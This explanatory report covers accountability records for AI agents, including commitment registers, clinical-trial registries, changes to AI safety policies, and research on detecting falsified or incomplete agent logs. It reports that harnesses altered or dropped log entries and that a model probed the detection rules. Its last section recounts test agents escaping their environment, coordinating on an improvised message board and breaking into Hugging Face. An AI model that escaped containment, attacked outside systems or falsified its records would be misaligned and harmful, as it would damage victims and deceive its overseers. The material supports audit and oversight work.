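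Entries after the registration record changes, evaluations, incidents, suspensions and the system's retirement. The keeper of this append-only register records a change by adding a revision that contains only the changed fields and the number of the entry it supersedes. In Reilly's worked example, a company registers a customer-support assistant as entry 4127. When the company starts sharing data with another processor, it records this in entry 4390 and leaves entry 4127 unchanged. To find out how the system was set up on a given date, a reader starts with the registration and applies the revisions in order up to that date.

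Each event record contains the time the operator claims for the event. At least once a day, the register's latest digest goes to an outside timestamp service and an independent archive. Reilly forbids verification software from reporting a record as verified without this outside evidence.

The field closest to a stated commitment is "purpose binding", which lists what the operator may use each category of data for. The operator has to record any change before the new use begins. Suppose the shop declares in March that it uses customers' messages only to decide on refunds. It starts using them for advertising in May but doesn't revise the declaration until June. The digests lodged in May show that the old declaration still applied when the advertising began. Reilly notes that the field doesn't stop the system from misusing the data, and a reviewer would have to learn about the advertising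 from another source.

Reilly's draft keeps statements and events in one chain, unlike the two-register design. The order of a promise and a later incident is therefore clear without comparing clocks, whereas two registers are numbered separately. But a single chain suits cases where one party writes everything, and the outcome register is most useful when the bank or the customer can write to it and the shop can't. Reilly's draft also doesn't link a statement to the event that contradicts it, and it has no rule for computing whether the operator kept its word.

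Its most useful addition is the completeness attestation, a signed statement, ideally quarterly, about what the register covers. It has to include:

- the companies, departments and purchasing channels in scope;
- how the operator looks for unregistered systems, for instance by reviewing expenses or network traffic;
- the period covered, and any gaps the operator knows of;
- the number of active systems, and the register digest to which that number refers;
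- the role of the person responsible.

Reilly admits that this doesn't reveal a missing system, but it gives the reviewer a signed claim to test, for example against payments to AI vendors. An operator that relies on departments to report their own systems has to say so, and Reilly advises readers to treat that operator's register as weak evidence of completeness.

The shop could make the same kind of statement about its promises. If the agent grants a thousand refunds a day, the shop might attest to 31,000 commitment records for March and explain that it compared them with the replies its email server sent. An auditor could then repeat that comparison.

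### Mandates and receipts in agent payments

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) separates permission from result for each purchase an agent makes for a person, so it would apply to the original purchase of order 88213 but not to the refund. In April 2026, Google released version 0.2 and donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association for open, secure sign-in standards. According to Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026), a working group chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa will review and develop the protocol, so the details may change.

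AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes two signed documents, or mandates. The Checkout Mandate shows the merchant what the agent may buy, and the Payment Mandate shows the payment companies what it may spend. Each mandate can be open, with limits for a future purchase, or closed, with the details of one purchase. When the user isn't present at the time of purchase, the process is this:

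1. The user approves limits, such as permitted shops and a maximum price, on a screen that no language model controls. The signed result is a pair of open mandates, which include the agent's public key.
2. The agent fills a basket, and the merchant signs the checkout, which contains the items, the price and the terms.
3. The agent signs two closed mandates, both of which contain the digest of the merchant's checkout.
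4. The merchant checks the purchase against the user's limits. The company that provides the card or account does the same for the payment. Both have to use ordinary deterministic code.
5. The merchant and its payment processor each return a signed receipt with the digest of the closed mandate it answers.

If the user is present, they see the final basket and approve the closed mandates directly. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives an example in which the user sets a $200 limit and the agent buys sneakers for $199. The limits can also include a payment period, such as 31 March to 30 April 2026.

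The receipts work much like outcome records. The merchant and the processor sign them, not the agent, and the digest ties each one to a specific authorisation. In a dispute, the reviewer recalculates the digests and checks that the four documents belong together. UCP, a shopping protocol that works with AP2, requires the checkout mandate to contain the merchant's signed terms, so the buyer's side signs those terms too, and neither side can easily claim later that it agreed to a different price.

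A mandate only permits an agent to buy, however, so an agent that finds no suitable sneakers hasn't broken a commitment. The merchant's signed checkout is closer to a stated commitment, because AP2 treats the signature as a sign that the merchant will fulfil the order. The checkout in the sneaker example includes the words "30-day returns", so a customer could use it to prove which return terms applied when she bought the shoes.

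But AP2 does not record whether the merchant honoured those terms. A receipt records "success" or "error" for the checkout or the payment, and nothing about delivery, returns or refunds. "30-day returns" is plain text, with no fields for a refund deadline or a way to measure it. AP2 does not specify how long the parties must keep these documents or how somebody can obtain them in a dispute. For the refund of 2 March, the shop would still need its own two registers.

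### How a shop could still look better than it is

The shop could avoid broken promises by making vague ones, such as paying "as soon as possible". In Cupid, a promise without an end date can never count as violated. A promise may also never count as violated if its deadline depends on an event that may never occur, such as "five days after our finance team completes its review". Chopra and Singh prove that a promise avoids both problems if its deadlines are finite and depend on no event other than the promise being made or its condition being met. Software can check the rule's wording for this, so the register could reject promises that fail the check on entry.

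It could also reject promises that no outcome can match, which Chopra and Singh call vacuous. For example, if the payment records contained no order number or other shared identifier, the database couldn't tell which payment belonged to which promise. These checks wouldn't catch "customers will be happier by June", which has a date but no agreed measure, or a promise to pay within a year, which almost any shop could keep. A person has to read the promises and decide whether they are worth anything.

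The registers are better at exposing promises written after the event. On 12 March, the shop might add a promise of payment within ten days and date it 2 March. The checkpoint of 2 March would not cover that record, so the reviewer would disregard its date. But with only one checkpoint each evening, it would be hard to tell whether a promise came before a payment made the same day, because the two registers are numbered separately. The register also doesn't show what the shop already knew when it made a promise. If the shop sees on 10 March that the bank has scheduled the payment for the next day, it can safely promise payment by 11 March.

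Results are harder to trust when the shop measures them itself. Its own system might show "refund sent" on 6 March, while the bank booked the payment on 11 March and the customer's account showed the money on 12 March. All three entries could be accurate. The commitment record settles which one counts, because it specified the bank's booking date before anyone knew the result. For a promise such as "our agent applies the refund rules correctly in 99% of cases", there may be no outside record to check. The shop can fix the test and the sample in advance and let an outsider draw the cases. If it does neither, the outcome record is little more than the shop's assessment of its own work.

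The shop could also make many promises and show only those it kept. If it made 1,000 promises on 2 March and presents 900, a checkpoint with a count of 1,000 shows that 100 are missing, and the reviewer should treat those as broken until the shop produces them. The count doesn't help if the shop keeps several registers. An operator can appear to predict three yes-or-no results by opening eight registers, one for each possible combination, and presenting only the one that turned out right. Reviewers therefore need a signed statement of how many registers exist, and a way to test it. They could ask a sample of the shop's customers for the replies they received and look for a commitment record matching each one. Medical researchers set up public trial registries partly to prevent the same selection.

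## What public registers of promises and results have shown

Before a clinical trial starts, the research team should record in a public registry what it plans to measure. The team reports the results separately, usually in a journal and often years later, and anyone can then compare the two. Developers of the most advanced AI models now publish dated promises too, in their safety policies. Both fields offer some evidence of what happens when promises and results are public but nobody has to reconcile them.

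### Planned measures and their history

A trial's registry entry lists planned measures, such as deaths within a year or blood pressure after twelve weeks. Medical researchers call these "outcomes" even before measuring them. The primary outcome is the main test of whether the treatment works, and the secondary ones add detail.

The plan matters because a team with many measures can usually find one that looks good. Suppose a useless drug has a 5% chance of appearing to work on any one measure. With 14 independent measures, it has a 51% chance of appearing to work on at least one. Real measures overlap, so the true figure is lower, but a team that picks its primary measure after seeing the data still has a good chance of reporting a success.

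Teams can update their entries, which is reasonable because plans change. Registries such as the American ClinicalTrials.gov keep the earlier versions with their dates. CONSORT, a set of reporting guidelines that 585 journals endorse, also allows changes after a trial starts, as long as the published paper declares and explains them. If it doesn't, researchers call the change outcome switching.

Late registration undermines all this, because a team that has already seen its results can list the measures that worked. The registry's timestamp will be genuine, but it won't show that the team planned to use those measures. A reader can compare the date of the first entry with the start of the trial, although the team also supplies the start date. Late edits cause the same problem. *Completeness and consistency of primary outcome reporting in COVID-19 publications* found that 19 of 87 registry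 entries had a changed primary measure. In nine of the 19, the team had registered in time but made the change retrospectively. The publications justified eight of the 19 changes.

### Fifty-eight letters to the editor

Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, checked every trial published between 19 October and 30 November 2015 in five leading medical journals, all on CONSORT's list of endorsers. For each trial, the team looked for a public protocol, or detailed plan, dated before the trial began, and used the registry entry if there was none. One researcher searched the paper for every planned measure, a second checked the work, and a senior academic repeated it in full. The process took one to seven hours per trial.

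If a paper declared a change to a measure, the team counted that measure as correctly reported. If a paper dropped, added or demoted a measure without declaring the change, the team sent the journal a short correction letter.

| Journal | Trials | Primary measures correctly reported | Letters sent | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 44% | 5 | 5 |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 25% | 2 | 2 |
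| *JAMA* | 13 | 82% | 11 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 71% | 20 | 16 |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 96% | 20 | 0 |
| All | 67 | 76% | 58 | 23 |

The papers also left out 45% of the planned secondary measures and added 365 new ones, about five per trial, without declaring them. The *New England Journal* did best on primary measures, but its papers correctly reported fewer than half of the secondary ones. The *BMJ* published its two letters only as online comments, though it formally corrected one trial. *The Lancet* took 150 days on average to print a letter.

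In their replies, the editors of the *New England Journal* wrote that any interested reader could compare the paper with the registry and the protocol, which had taken trained researchers up to seven hours. They and the editors of *JAMA* also cited lack of space, although papers routinely included unplanned measures. *JAMA*'s editors considered inaccurate registry entries the responsibility of the people who oversee registries. The editors of *Annals* wrote that pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship". The *New England Journal*'s editors denied that the journal had ever required authors to comply with CONSORT.

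The editors had a valid criticism of the registries. For one trial, Goldacre and colleagues found three different sets of planned measures in two registries and a protocol, all from the same period. But several editors seemed to think CONSORT forbade changes, when it only asks authors to disclose such discrepancies. In another dispute, the *New England Journal* confused a test in the fourth week of treatment with one four weeks after treatment ended.

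The figure of 58 trials out of 67 includes every paper with at least one undeclared discrepancy, however small, so it sounds worse than it is. The team did not judge whether any discrepancy affected a paper's conclusions, and its sample was narrow, covering five journals over six weeks. The coding seems sound, since the team published all its data sheets and knows of only two errors among 756 discrepancies. The team also added two measures to its own study after planning it, and disclosed that it had done so.

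### Changes that only the history reveals

Holst, Haslberger and colleagues (2023), in *Frequency of multiple changes to prespecified primary outcomes of clinical trials*, examined every version of the registry entries for 1,746 randomised trials. German university medical centres had completed the trials between 2009 and 2017 and published their results by 2022. In 23% of the trials, the investigators running the trial changed a primary outcome in the registry after it began.

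Holst and colleagues also read the published papers for a random sample of 292 trials. In 55% of these trials, a primary measure changed at some point, and in 23% the change was major, meaning that the team added or dropped a primary measure or swapped it with a secondary one. Only two of the 161 papers on trials with changed primary measures mentioned any change.

In 14% of the sample, the paper matched the latest registry entry, and only older versions showed that the team had changed its plan. The shop's editable row hid changes in the same way. In 131 of the 1,746 trials, the team changed the registered primary measure after publishing the results, although only 36 of these changes were major.

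The 55% isn't evidence of a rise since 2015. It includes minor changes, such as a more precise description of a test, and the reviewers often disagreed at first about whether a paper matched its registry entry. Earlier studies typically compared the paper with a single version of the entry, and a 2015 review of 27 of them found that a median of 31% of trials had a discrepancy in a primary measure. Rates also vary by field. *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials*, a literature review, cites an analysis that found switching in 18% of 216 cancer trials. Switching was common among the trials Holst and colleagues studied, which ended in 2017 or before, but it may have become rarer since, because trials registered more recently were less likely to have a discrepancy.

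The registries made it possible to count the switches but evidently did not prevent them. The weak point is enforcement. Many countries require registration by law, but each party leaves it to another to check papers against the registry. Peer reviewers do so in only a minority of cases, according to Holst and colleagues, and the editors of *Annals* said that registries don't routinely check whether their data match the protocol. Journals can reject or correct a paper, yet most of the letters to them went unpublished. The COMPare team compared the records but had no power to correct them.

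### Anthropic's pledge to pause

AI developers' safety policies are a harder case, because the developer writes the promise, keeps its history and reports the results. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. Anthropic (2023) presented it as a public commitment to a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as an AI model directly causing thousands of deaths. The framework required stronger safeguards as models became more capable.

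The original text of Anthropic's policy stated that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic was more direct in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, where it called the pause a "commitment" and said it was adopting the policy unilaterally.

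Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) summed up the promise as "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic kept the sentence in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) and, two months later, in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025).

An escape clause in a footnote had meanwhile weakened Anthropic's pledge, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI. Under the first version, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. Under the second, it could lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund think that many people nevertheless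 took the pledge as binding and that Anthropic failed to correct them.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), effective from 24 February, dropped the pledge. The policy separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company promises to maintain its existing protections, but most of the stricter ones intended for more capable models are recommendations.

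Some promises to delay remain. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the latest version, they cover "highly capable" models, which could replace the company's entire research staff at competitive cost or are helping to double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic will delay such a model as needed in two situations:

- It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, and it cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
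- It has strong evidence that all competitors with such models, or close to having them, can make that argument, and its own safeguards are weaker than theirs.

One reckless competitor close behind would therefore cancel both promises. Anthropic also judges for itself whether either situation applies, and admits that it will often lack the information to tell. It says it would strongly consider a pause in other cases, but no one could hold it to that.

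### Reasons, objections and whether Anthropic broke its word

The policy's main argument is that the danger depends on what all developers do. If one pauses and the others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic (2026), announcing version 3.0, adds that its tests could not clearly establish whether a model had passed a danger threshold, that governments had been slow to act, and that no company could meet the highest security requirements alone. Williams and Freund report a further reason, which seems to me the hardest to dismiss: the old rules gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, since admitting it could trigger a pause.

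Critics object more to the reversal than to the reasoning behind it. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely consider its commitments broken, and that some now regard all such promises from AI developers as worthless. Williams and Freund worry that the change makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will use it as an excuse to weaken their own policies. Williams and Freund still came to view the new version more favourably than they had at first. They prefer an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't have kept, and they doubt that it would ever have paused.

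Under the rules of both registers, the pledge was withdrawn or replaced, not broken, if its condition had not been met by 24 February. Anthropic says it had not. On 10 February, the company announced that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached the threshold for automating the work of a junior researcher, but conceded that ruling this out was becoming difficult and more subjective than it would like. Reaching the threshold would have required a written case that the company had the risks under control. Two weeks later, the new policy removed that threshold. Nothing suggests that the timing was improper, but outsiders have only the company's word that the old condition was still unmet. The pledge was also not owed to anyone who could have released Anthropic from it, whereas the customer could have agreed to wait for her refund.

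### What the version history makes visible

Anthropic's policy page lists the versions with their dates and, for several of them, offers a copy with the changes marked. These copies make even small changes easy to find. Version 2.2 changed a footnote so that the security standard no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders. Version 3.4 guaranteed that at least 200 employees would see unredacted risk reports, instead of all staff with regular clearance.

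The largest change is harder to follow. The page has no redline for version 3.0, and the changelog describes it as a "comprehensive rewrite" and refers readers to the announcement, which does not contain the word "pause". But Williams and Freund quote Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, as calling the move away from implied commitments to pause the biggest change in the new version. Anyone could check this because the old versions were still online.

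A version history shows how a promise changed, but not whether the company kept it. Outsiders mostly depend on the company's own reports for that. In October 2024, Anthropic listed several ways it had fallen short in the policy's first year. One set of tests, for example, came three days after the three-month deadline. The new policy extended the interval to six months, much as the shop's version 8 extended its payment deadline. Unlike the shop, Anthropic disclosed the missed deadline along with the change.

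Version 3.0 makes this reporting more systematic. The company sets out its goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, keeps past roadmaps online, and must mention any missed goals in a Risk Report every three to six months. This is close to keeping separate registers for promises and results, but the company states that the goals are not "hard commitments", and it both sets and grades them. Outside review of the reports is required only in narrow circumstances.

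### Scoring sixteen companies

Outsiders can also try to assemble the missing results. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* for eight promises that AI companies made to the US government from July 2023 onwards. These ranged from testing models for dangerous abilities to protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The White House had not set up a way to monitor the promises.

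The researchers divided the promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, worded as in the original text. For each of 16 companies, they searched for documents the company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off date. On protecting model weights, eleven companies scored zero and none scored above two thirds. The paper gives the average for that promise as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but 17% is presumably right, because those scores can't average more than 21%.

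A company could act on a promise and still score zero if the team found too little public evidence of it. Only one of the eight promises was about public reporting, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security practices private. The scores therefore measure disclosure at least as much as conduct. Companies that make no models for generating sound or images automatically passed the promise to label such content, which helped raise its average score to 92%. Some promises, such as "empowering trust and safety teams", were so vague that the team had to devise its own tests for them. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what would count as fulfilling them and require companies to publish what they did, for instance after six months.

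### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Two US states have turned part of this into law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires developers to publish their frameworks and any material changes.

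Unlike the COMPare team, California's attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53 of up to $1 million per violation, including when a developer fails to follow its own framework. But someone must first notice the failure, which is difficult if the evidence is inside the company. SB 53 also requires quarterly reports on catastrophic risk, as Williams and Freund mention, but the developer writes those too.

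Whether California can enforce a promise also depends on which document contains it. Anthropic addresses its legal duties in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework and calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary, so the attorney general probably cannot enforce a promise that appears only in the policy. California can penalise a developer for breaking a promise that is still in force, but SB 53 does not stop the developer from weakening or withdrawing the promise beforehand, as long as it publishes the change and gives reasons.

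## Whether the trail is complete and who else must keep a record

A regulator that wants to penalise a developer for breaking its safety framework has to rely largely on records the developer wrote. The reviewer of the shop's refunds likewise has to rely largely on the shop's records. Suppose the shop claims that its agent paid no refund above €200 in March. The trail lists 31,000 refunds, all within the limit, and all the digests and the witness's checkpoints match. The reviewer still can't confirm the claim, because the agent may have paid a refund that the harness never recorded.

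### Two histories, one trail

A reviewer who reads only the trail can't tell whether the claim is true. Suppose the agent paid those 31,000 refunds in March and nothing else. Now suppose it also paid €900 to a stranger, and the harness wrote no record of it. The trail would be identical in both cases, down to the last digest and checkpoint, so the reviewer would have to give the same answer in both, and either "true" or "false" would be wrong in one of them.

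Zhao and his co-authors turn this argument into a proof, under the following assumptions:

- The audited party, meaning the agent and the team that runs it, writes its own records and may sign them. It can leave out an action, but it never records one that didn't happen.
- An independent writer, such as a mail gateway run by another team, accurately records whatever passes through it. The audited party can't alter or forge those records.
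- If an independent writer records an approval under somebody's account, the account holder gave it.
- The reviewer follows a rule that never confirms a false claim and never rejects a true one.

Now suppose that, whatever happened in March, one more violation could have occurred without changing any independent record the reviewer reads. Under these assumptions, the reviewer's rule can never confirm that no violation occurred, even if the operator's own entries are signed, hash-chained and checkpointed externally.

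A harness can also invent entries, contrary to the first assumption, but dropping that assumption doesn't help the operator because it only adds more histories that fit the same trail. The condition about the extra violation matters more. If the agent can pay only from one bank account, and the reviewer has the bank's full statement for March, the €900 would appear there and the reviewer could tell the two histories apart.

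Refuting the claim is much easier than confirming it. One proven €900 payment by the agent is enough to refute it, even if half the other records are missing. To confirm it, the reviewer needs evidence that would have revealed any violation, wherever it occurred. The proof establishes only a necessary condition for having such evidence. Zhao points out that sufficient evidence requires more, such as a gateway that no action can bypass.

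Zhao constructs an example in which a firm's document agent keeps a signed, chained log. The log passes verification and lists three emails with attachments to outsiders, but the mail gateway delivered four. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route it doesn't log, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. The auditor can't tell who is responsible until the gateway also records which program sent each message. The firm could rule out the third explanation by not letting staff use the agent's account.

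### What a careful reader notices

Dai and colleagues used five coding harnesses and fourteen programming tasks to test whether an experienced reader would notice a gap in a record. Three AI models and a panel of people read the resulting records and had to say what the agent had done, what fault it had been fixing, and whether somebody had altered the record.

With the records, the three models named the fault in 91%, 81% and 74% of runs, compared with at most 17% when they had only the final code. The models were much worse at noticing when a record had been altered. To test this, the researchers altered 115 records in one place each, by removing an entry, changing one, or adding a false one. They refined the alterations until a strong model, shown both versions side by side, could pick out the altered one no more often than chance. Cruder alterations would therefore be easier to catch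 than these were.

| Reader | Altered copies called altered | Clean originals called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85% | 42% |
| Majority of three people | 37% | 10% |

Claude Sonnet 5 was best at telling altered records from clean ones, but it still missed half of the alterations. Gemini separated them almost as well, but it wrongly flagged two in five clean records. Even Sonnet's 5% false-alarm rate is a serious problem if alterations are rare. If one record in a hundred were altered, Sonnet would flag 544 out of 10,000, and only 49 of those flags would be right. Large alterations were no easier to spot than small ones.

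Omissions were the hardest to notice. The researchers asked Sonnet and DeepSeek directly whether each of the 28 records that aider had falsified was faithful. Half were missing a reply and half contained an invented sentence. Sonnet called 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek flagged honest records more often than incomplete ones. Both models were good at recognising the invented sentences when asked directly, but when asked only what had happened, Sonnet quoted the invented sentence as the agent's own report every time.

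The models also misjudged the strength of their evidence. Dai and colleagues asked them to quote the passages behind each answer and identify which of these rested on anything other than the agent's own statements. The models overstated that share by 18 to 55 percentage points. Giving them a second record from outside the harness barely changed how often they named the fault, so the researchers stopped relying on the models' judgement and had a program compare the two records.

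None of the 16 frameworks examined would have supplied such a second account, and 14 either kept no durable record of their sessions or rewrote or deleted that record in normal operation. The sample covers only software with public source code, so it leaves out closed products such as Claude Code.

### A ledger outside the harness

A harness has to do two things that an outside recorder can observe. It calls the model, and it acts on the computer. Dai and colleagues placed a recorder at each of these points and stored what both recorded in a *ledger* that the harness couldn't write to. The comparison works like this:

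1. A proxy between the harness and the model saves every request and every reply.
2. A second recorder notes every process that starts and every file that changes.
3. A program splits the harness's own record into units, such as a piece of text, a tool call or a tool's result. It looks for each unit in the ledger. A unit with no counterpart is one that the harness invented or changed.
4. The program then searches in the other direction. An entry in the ledger with no counterpart in the record is one that the harness left out.

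Each log format needs a splitting rule of 15 to 26 lines and a short list of exemptions for text that the harness legitimately writes, such as an error message to the model. The rest of the mechanism takes about 230 lines of code. The ledger has its own hash chain, and a public service timestamps its latest entry.

| Test | False entries or omissions found | Clean records flagged as containing false entries |
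|---|---|---|
| Records that aider falsified as it ran | 28 of 28 | not measured |
| Altered records from runs that played no part in writing the rules, five formats | 109 of 115 | 37 of 115, or 1 with exemptions added later |
| Runs with a third model, rules fixed beforehand, three harnesses | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| Later runs of the other two harnesses, same rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

Aider's own hash chain had verified on all 28 of the records in the first row.

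Most of the 37 false alarms in the second row had the same cause. The result of the last tool call in a run never goes back to the model, so the record of model traffic doesn't contain it, and the program flagged it as invented. The researchers had written an exemption for this in one format before the test, and extended it to two others after reading the records. With every exemption in place, the program flagged only one clean record. Neither number is a good estimate of how the method would perform on new records, because the first includes a known, fixable fault and the second benefits from hindsight.

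For the third row, the researchers therefore committed all rules and exemptions before the first run. They found 19 of 19 invented entries, 16 of 17 changed ones and 29 of 30 omissions. The search for false entries flagged none of the 84 clean records. The search for omissions correctly flagged 15 of them, all from SWE-agent, which had dropped calls that the model had made.

Zero false alarms in 84 records is encouraging, but a sample that small is also consistent with an actual false-alarm rate of up to about 3.5%. At that rate, a shop with a thousand refunds a day could get 35 false alarms daily. The shop would want a longer trial before letting the program decide which refunds to investigate.

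The storage requirement is manageable. The ledger needed only 1.08 times the space of the records it checked, but it took up 2.78 times their space because two of the harnesses rewrite their whole file at every step and the researchers kept each copy. For the shop, the comparison should be with its store of full messages and replies, which is far larger than the compact records in its trail.

### What the ledger can miss

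A harness can also give the model false results. In another 14 runs, Dai and colleagues had software change any failed test result to a passed one before it reached the model or the record. The ledger's model traffic then contained the same false result. The other recorder had noted the exit code, a number that shows whether a program succeeded or failed. That code exposed the change in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide, with no false alarms in 14 runs without tampering.

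But the exit code doesn't show what a program produced. If the refund agent's harness looked up order 88213 successfully and then gave the model a price of €150 instead of €120, both recorders could miss the error. The order database would have to keep its own record of what it returned.

A model that knew the rules tried to evade them and found one weakness, which the researchers fixed before a second round of attempts.

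The ledger can also include only what the two recording points capture. In the 84 runs with fixed rules, the researchers blocked every network route except the one through the proxy, and no other outside connection succeeded. If an operator leaves other routes open, it can miss an action even when it compares its records perfectly. The experiments, all run by one research team, covered only coding tasks of at most seven minutes, so they provide little evidence about an agent that handles customers for months.

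Finally, Dai and colleagues had to assume that whoever runs the ledger is honest, which is a large assumption if the operator runs it. To test the assumption on their own ledger, they retrieved the model provider's stored copies of all 708 calls in the 84 runs. Every copy matched the ledger byte for byte.

### Which second writer suits the refund agent

The process and file recorder would be of limited use to the shop, because the recipient of a refund is named in a payment order sent over the network. The shop has several other candidates for a second writer.

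| Second writer | What it could hold about a refund | What it would miss | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment gateway that every order has to pass | The exact amount, recipient, request key and sending program | Orders sent by another route; the reasons for the refund | The shop's IT department |
| Authorisation server, which issues permissions | Who approved a large refund, for which amount and account | Whether the payment went out | The shop |
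| Model provider | The text sent to the model and its reply, including the proposed amount | Whatever the harness did without the model | An outside company that sells to the shop |
| Counterparty, here the bank | The payment, its date and the recipient's account | The policy, the approval and any refused requests | An outside company |

Zhao uses the first two in his example. They are practical because many firms already run both, and they record what an agent's own log often leaves out. They are less independent than they look, because the teams that run the gateway and the agent may have the same manager. A second writer can also lose records. In the same example, a storage migration destroys an hour of the authorisation server's log, and the agent's entry for an email sent in that hour lists no approval. The auditor can't report a violation, because the approval may have been in the lost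 log.

The provider's copy is harder for the shop to influence, but it covers only the conversation, not payment. An auditor should also ask for the provider's full list of calls. Dai and colleagues fetched the copies one by one, using each call's identifier. If an operator had removed a call from its ledger and supplied the identifiers itself, an auditor using this method wouldn't know to ask for the missing call.

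For payments, the bank is the best choice because it has its own reasons to keep accurate books and records a payment whichever program ordered it. Recipients are counterparties too, but they tend to report only missing payments. A customer will complain if her refund doesn't arrive, but the stranger who received €900 by mistake may well keep quiet.

The shop can apply the two-way comparison to its payment orders and the bank's statement. With invented entries, it might find these cases:

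| In the shop's trail | In the bank's books | What it could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Order for €120, key 4471-A | €120, key 4471-A | The records match |
| Order for €80 | Nothing | The order failed or is still waiting, or the harness recorded an order it never sent |
| Nothing | €900 to an unknown account | The harness omitted a refund, or somebody else used the account |
| Order for €120 | €150 under the same key | Somebody changed the order on its way, or changed the record |

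The delay between order and payment would cause many false alarms. The shop ordered the refund in case 4471 on 2 March and the bank paid it on 11 March, so a comparison on the evening of 2 March would have put it in the second row. The shop should match entries by request key, not by date, and allow some days before it treats an unmatched order as suspicious. It should look into a payment with no order, the third row, the same day.

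Zhao suggests that standards should ask operators to name a second writer for every kind of consequential action and to compare the records routinely. He wants that writer to keep only the fields needed for the comparison, with limits on access and storage time. For refunds, the second writer would keep the amount, the recipient, the request key, the time and the sender, but not the customer's letter about her broken kettle.

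### Who had which records of the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on computer-security tasks escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. The incident is a useful case because the operator, the victim and an outside investigator each worked from different records.

In its technical report, OpenAI describes security alerts, the agents' activity on its internal systems, and the preserved storage of an internal software service that the agents had turned into a message board. OpenAI also had transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning.

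Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws mainly on copies of about 1,300 transcripts and of the message board. The investigators could request data from OpenAI but couldn't directly search its systems.

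Hugging Face had its own evidence of the intrusion. According to a passage quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), it reconstructed the agents' actions from logs the agents had left on an outside code sandbox, a rented computing environment.

Hugging Face and OpenAI had to compare their records to connect them. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. The next day, OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the breach affected its data. On 19 July, an alert about unusual activity led OpenAI to investigate its own agents. On 20 July, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with another company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in. It had also found the address of OpenAI's internal service and the same outside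 storage account. The credentials and the account linked the two companies' records, as the request key did in the refund case, because both companies had recorded them independently.

OpenAI had earlier warnings in its own records. According to OpenAI, an alert on 27 June led responders to the evaluation and the improvised message board, but on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. On 5 July, after another alert, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of the service. The responders took the service offline and preserved its storage, and security evaluations resumed on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incident response didn't yet understand the message board's significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed or failed to act on these warnings, and OpenAI concedes that some early signals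 could have triggered a faster response.

A second writer wouldn't have helped with that, because OpenAI had the records and somebody had read them. Its automated monitoring of agents' reasoning had concentrated on internal coding work, and the company has since extended it to training and evaluation. OpenAI says the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but it made that estimate knowing what to look for.

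### Why the counts differ

Most of the differences between the large numbers in the reports arise because the numbers count different things. Hugging Face first reported "tens of thousands" of automated actions, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026). Hugging Face's later timeline has about 17,600.

| Number | What it counts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Tens of thousands | Automated actions, in Hugging Face's first account | Axios |
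| About 17,600 | Actions that Hugging Face could recover, in about 6,280 clusters | Schneier |
| About 1.2 million | Raw entries on the message board | METR |
| Over 70,000 | Complete messages and files assembled from those entries | METR |
| About 1,200 | Agents that used the message board | METR |
| About 700 | Agents that took part in the attack | METR |

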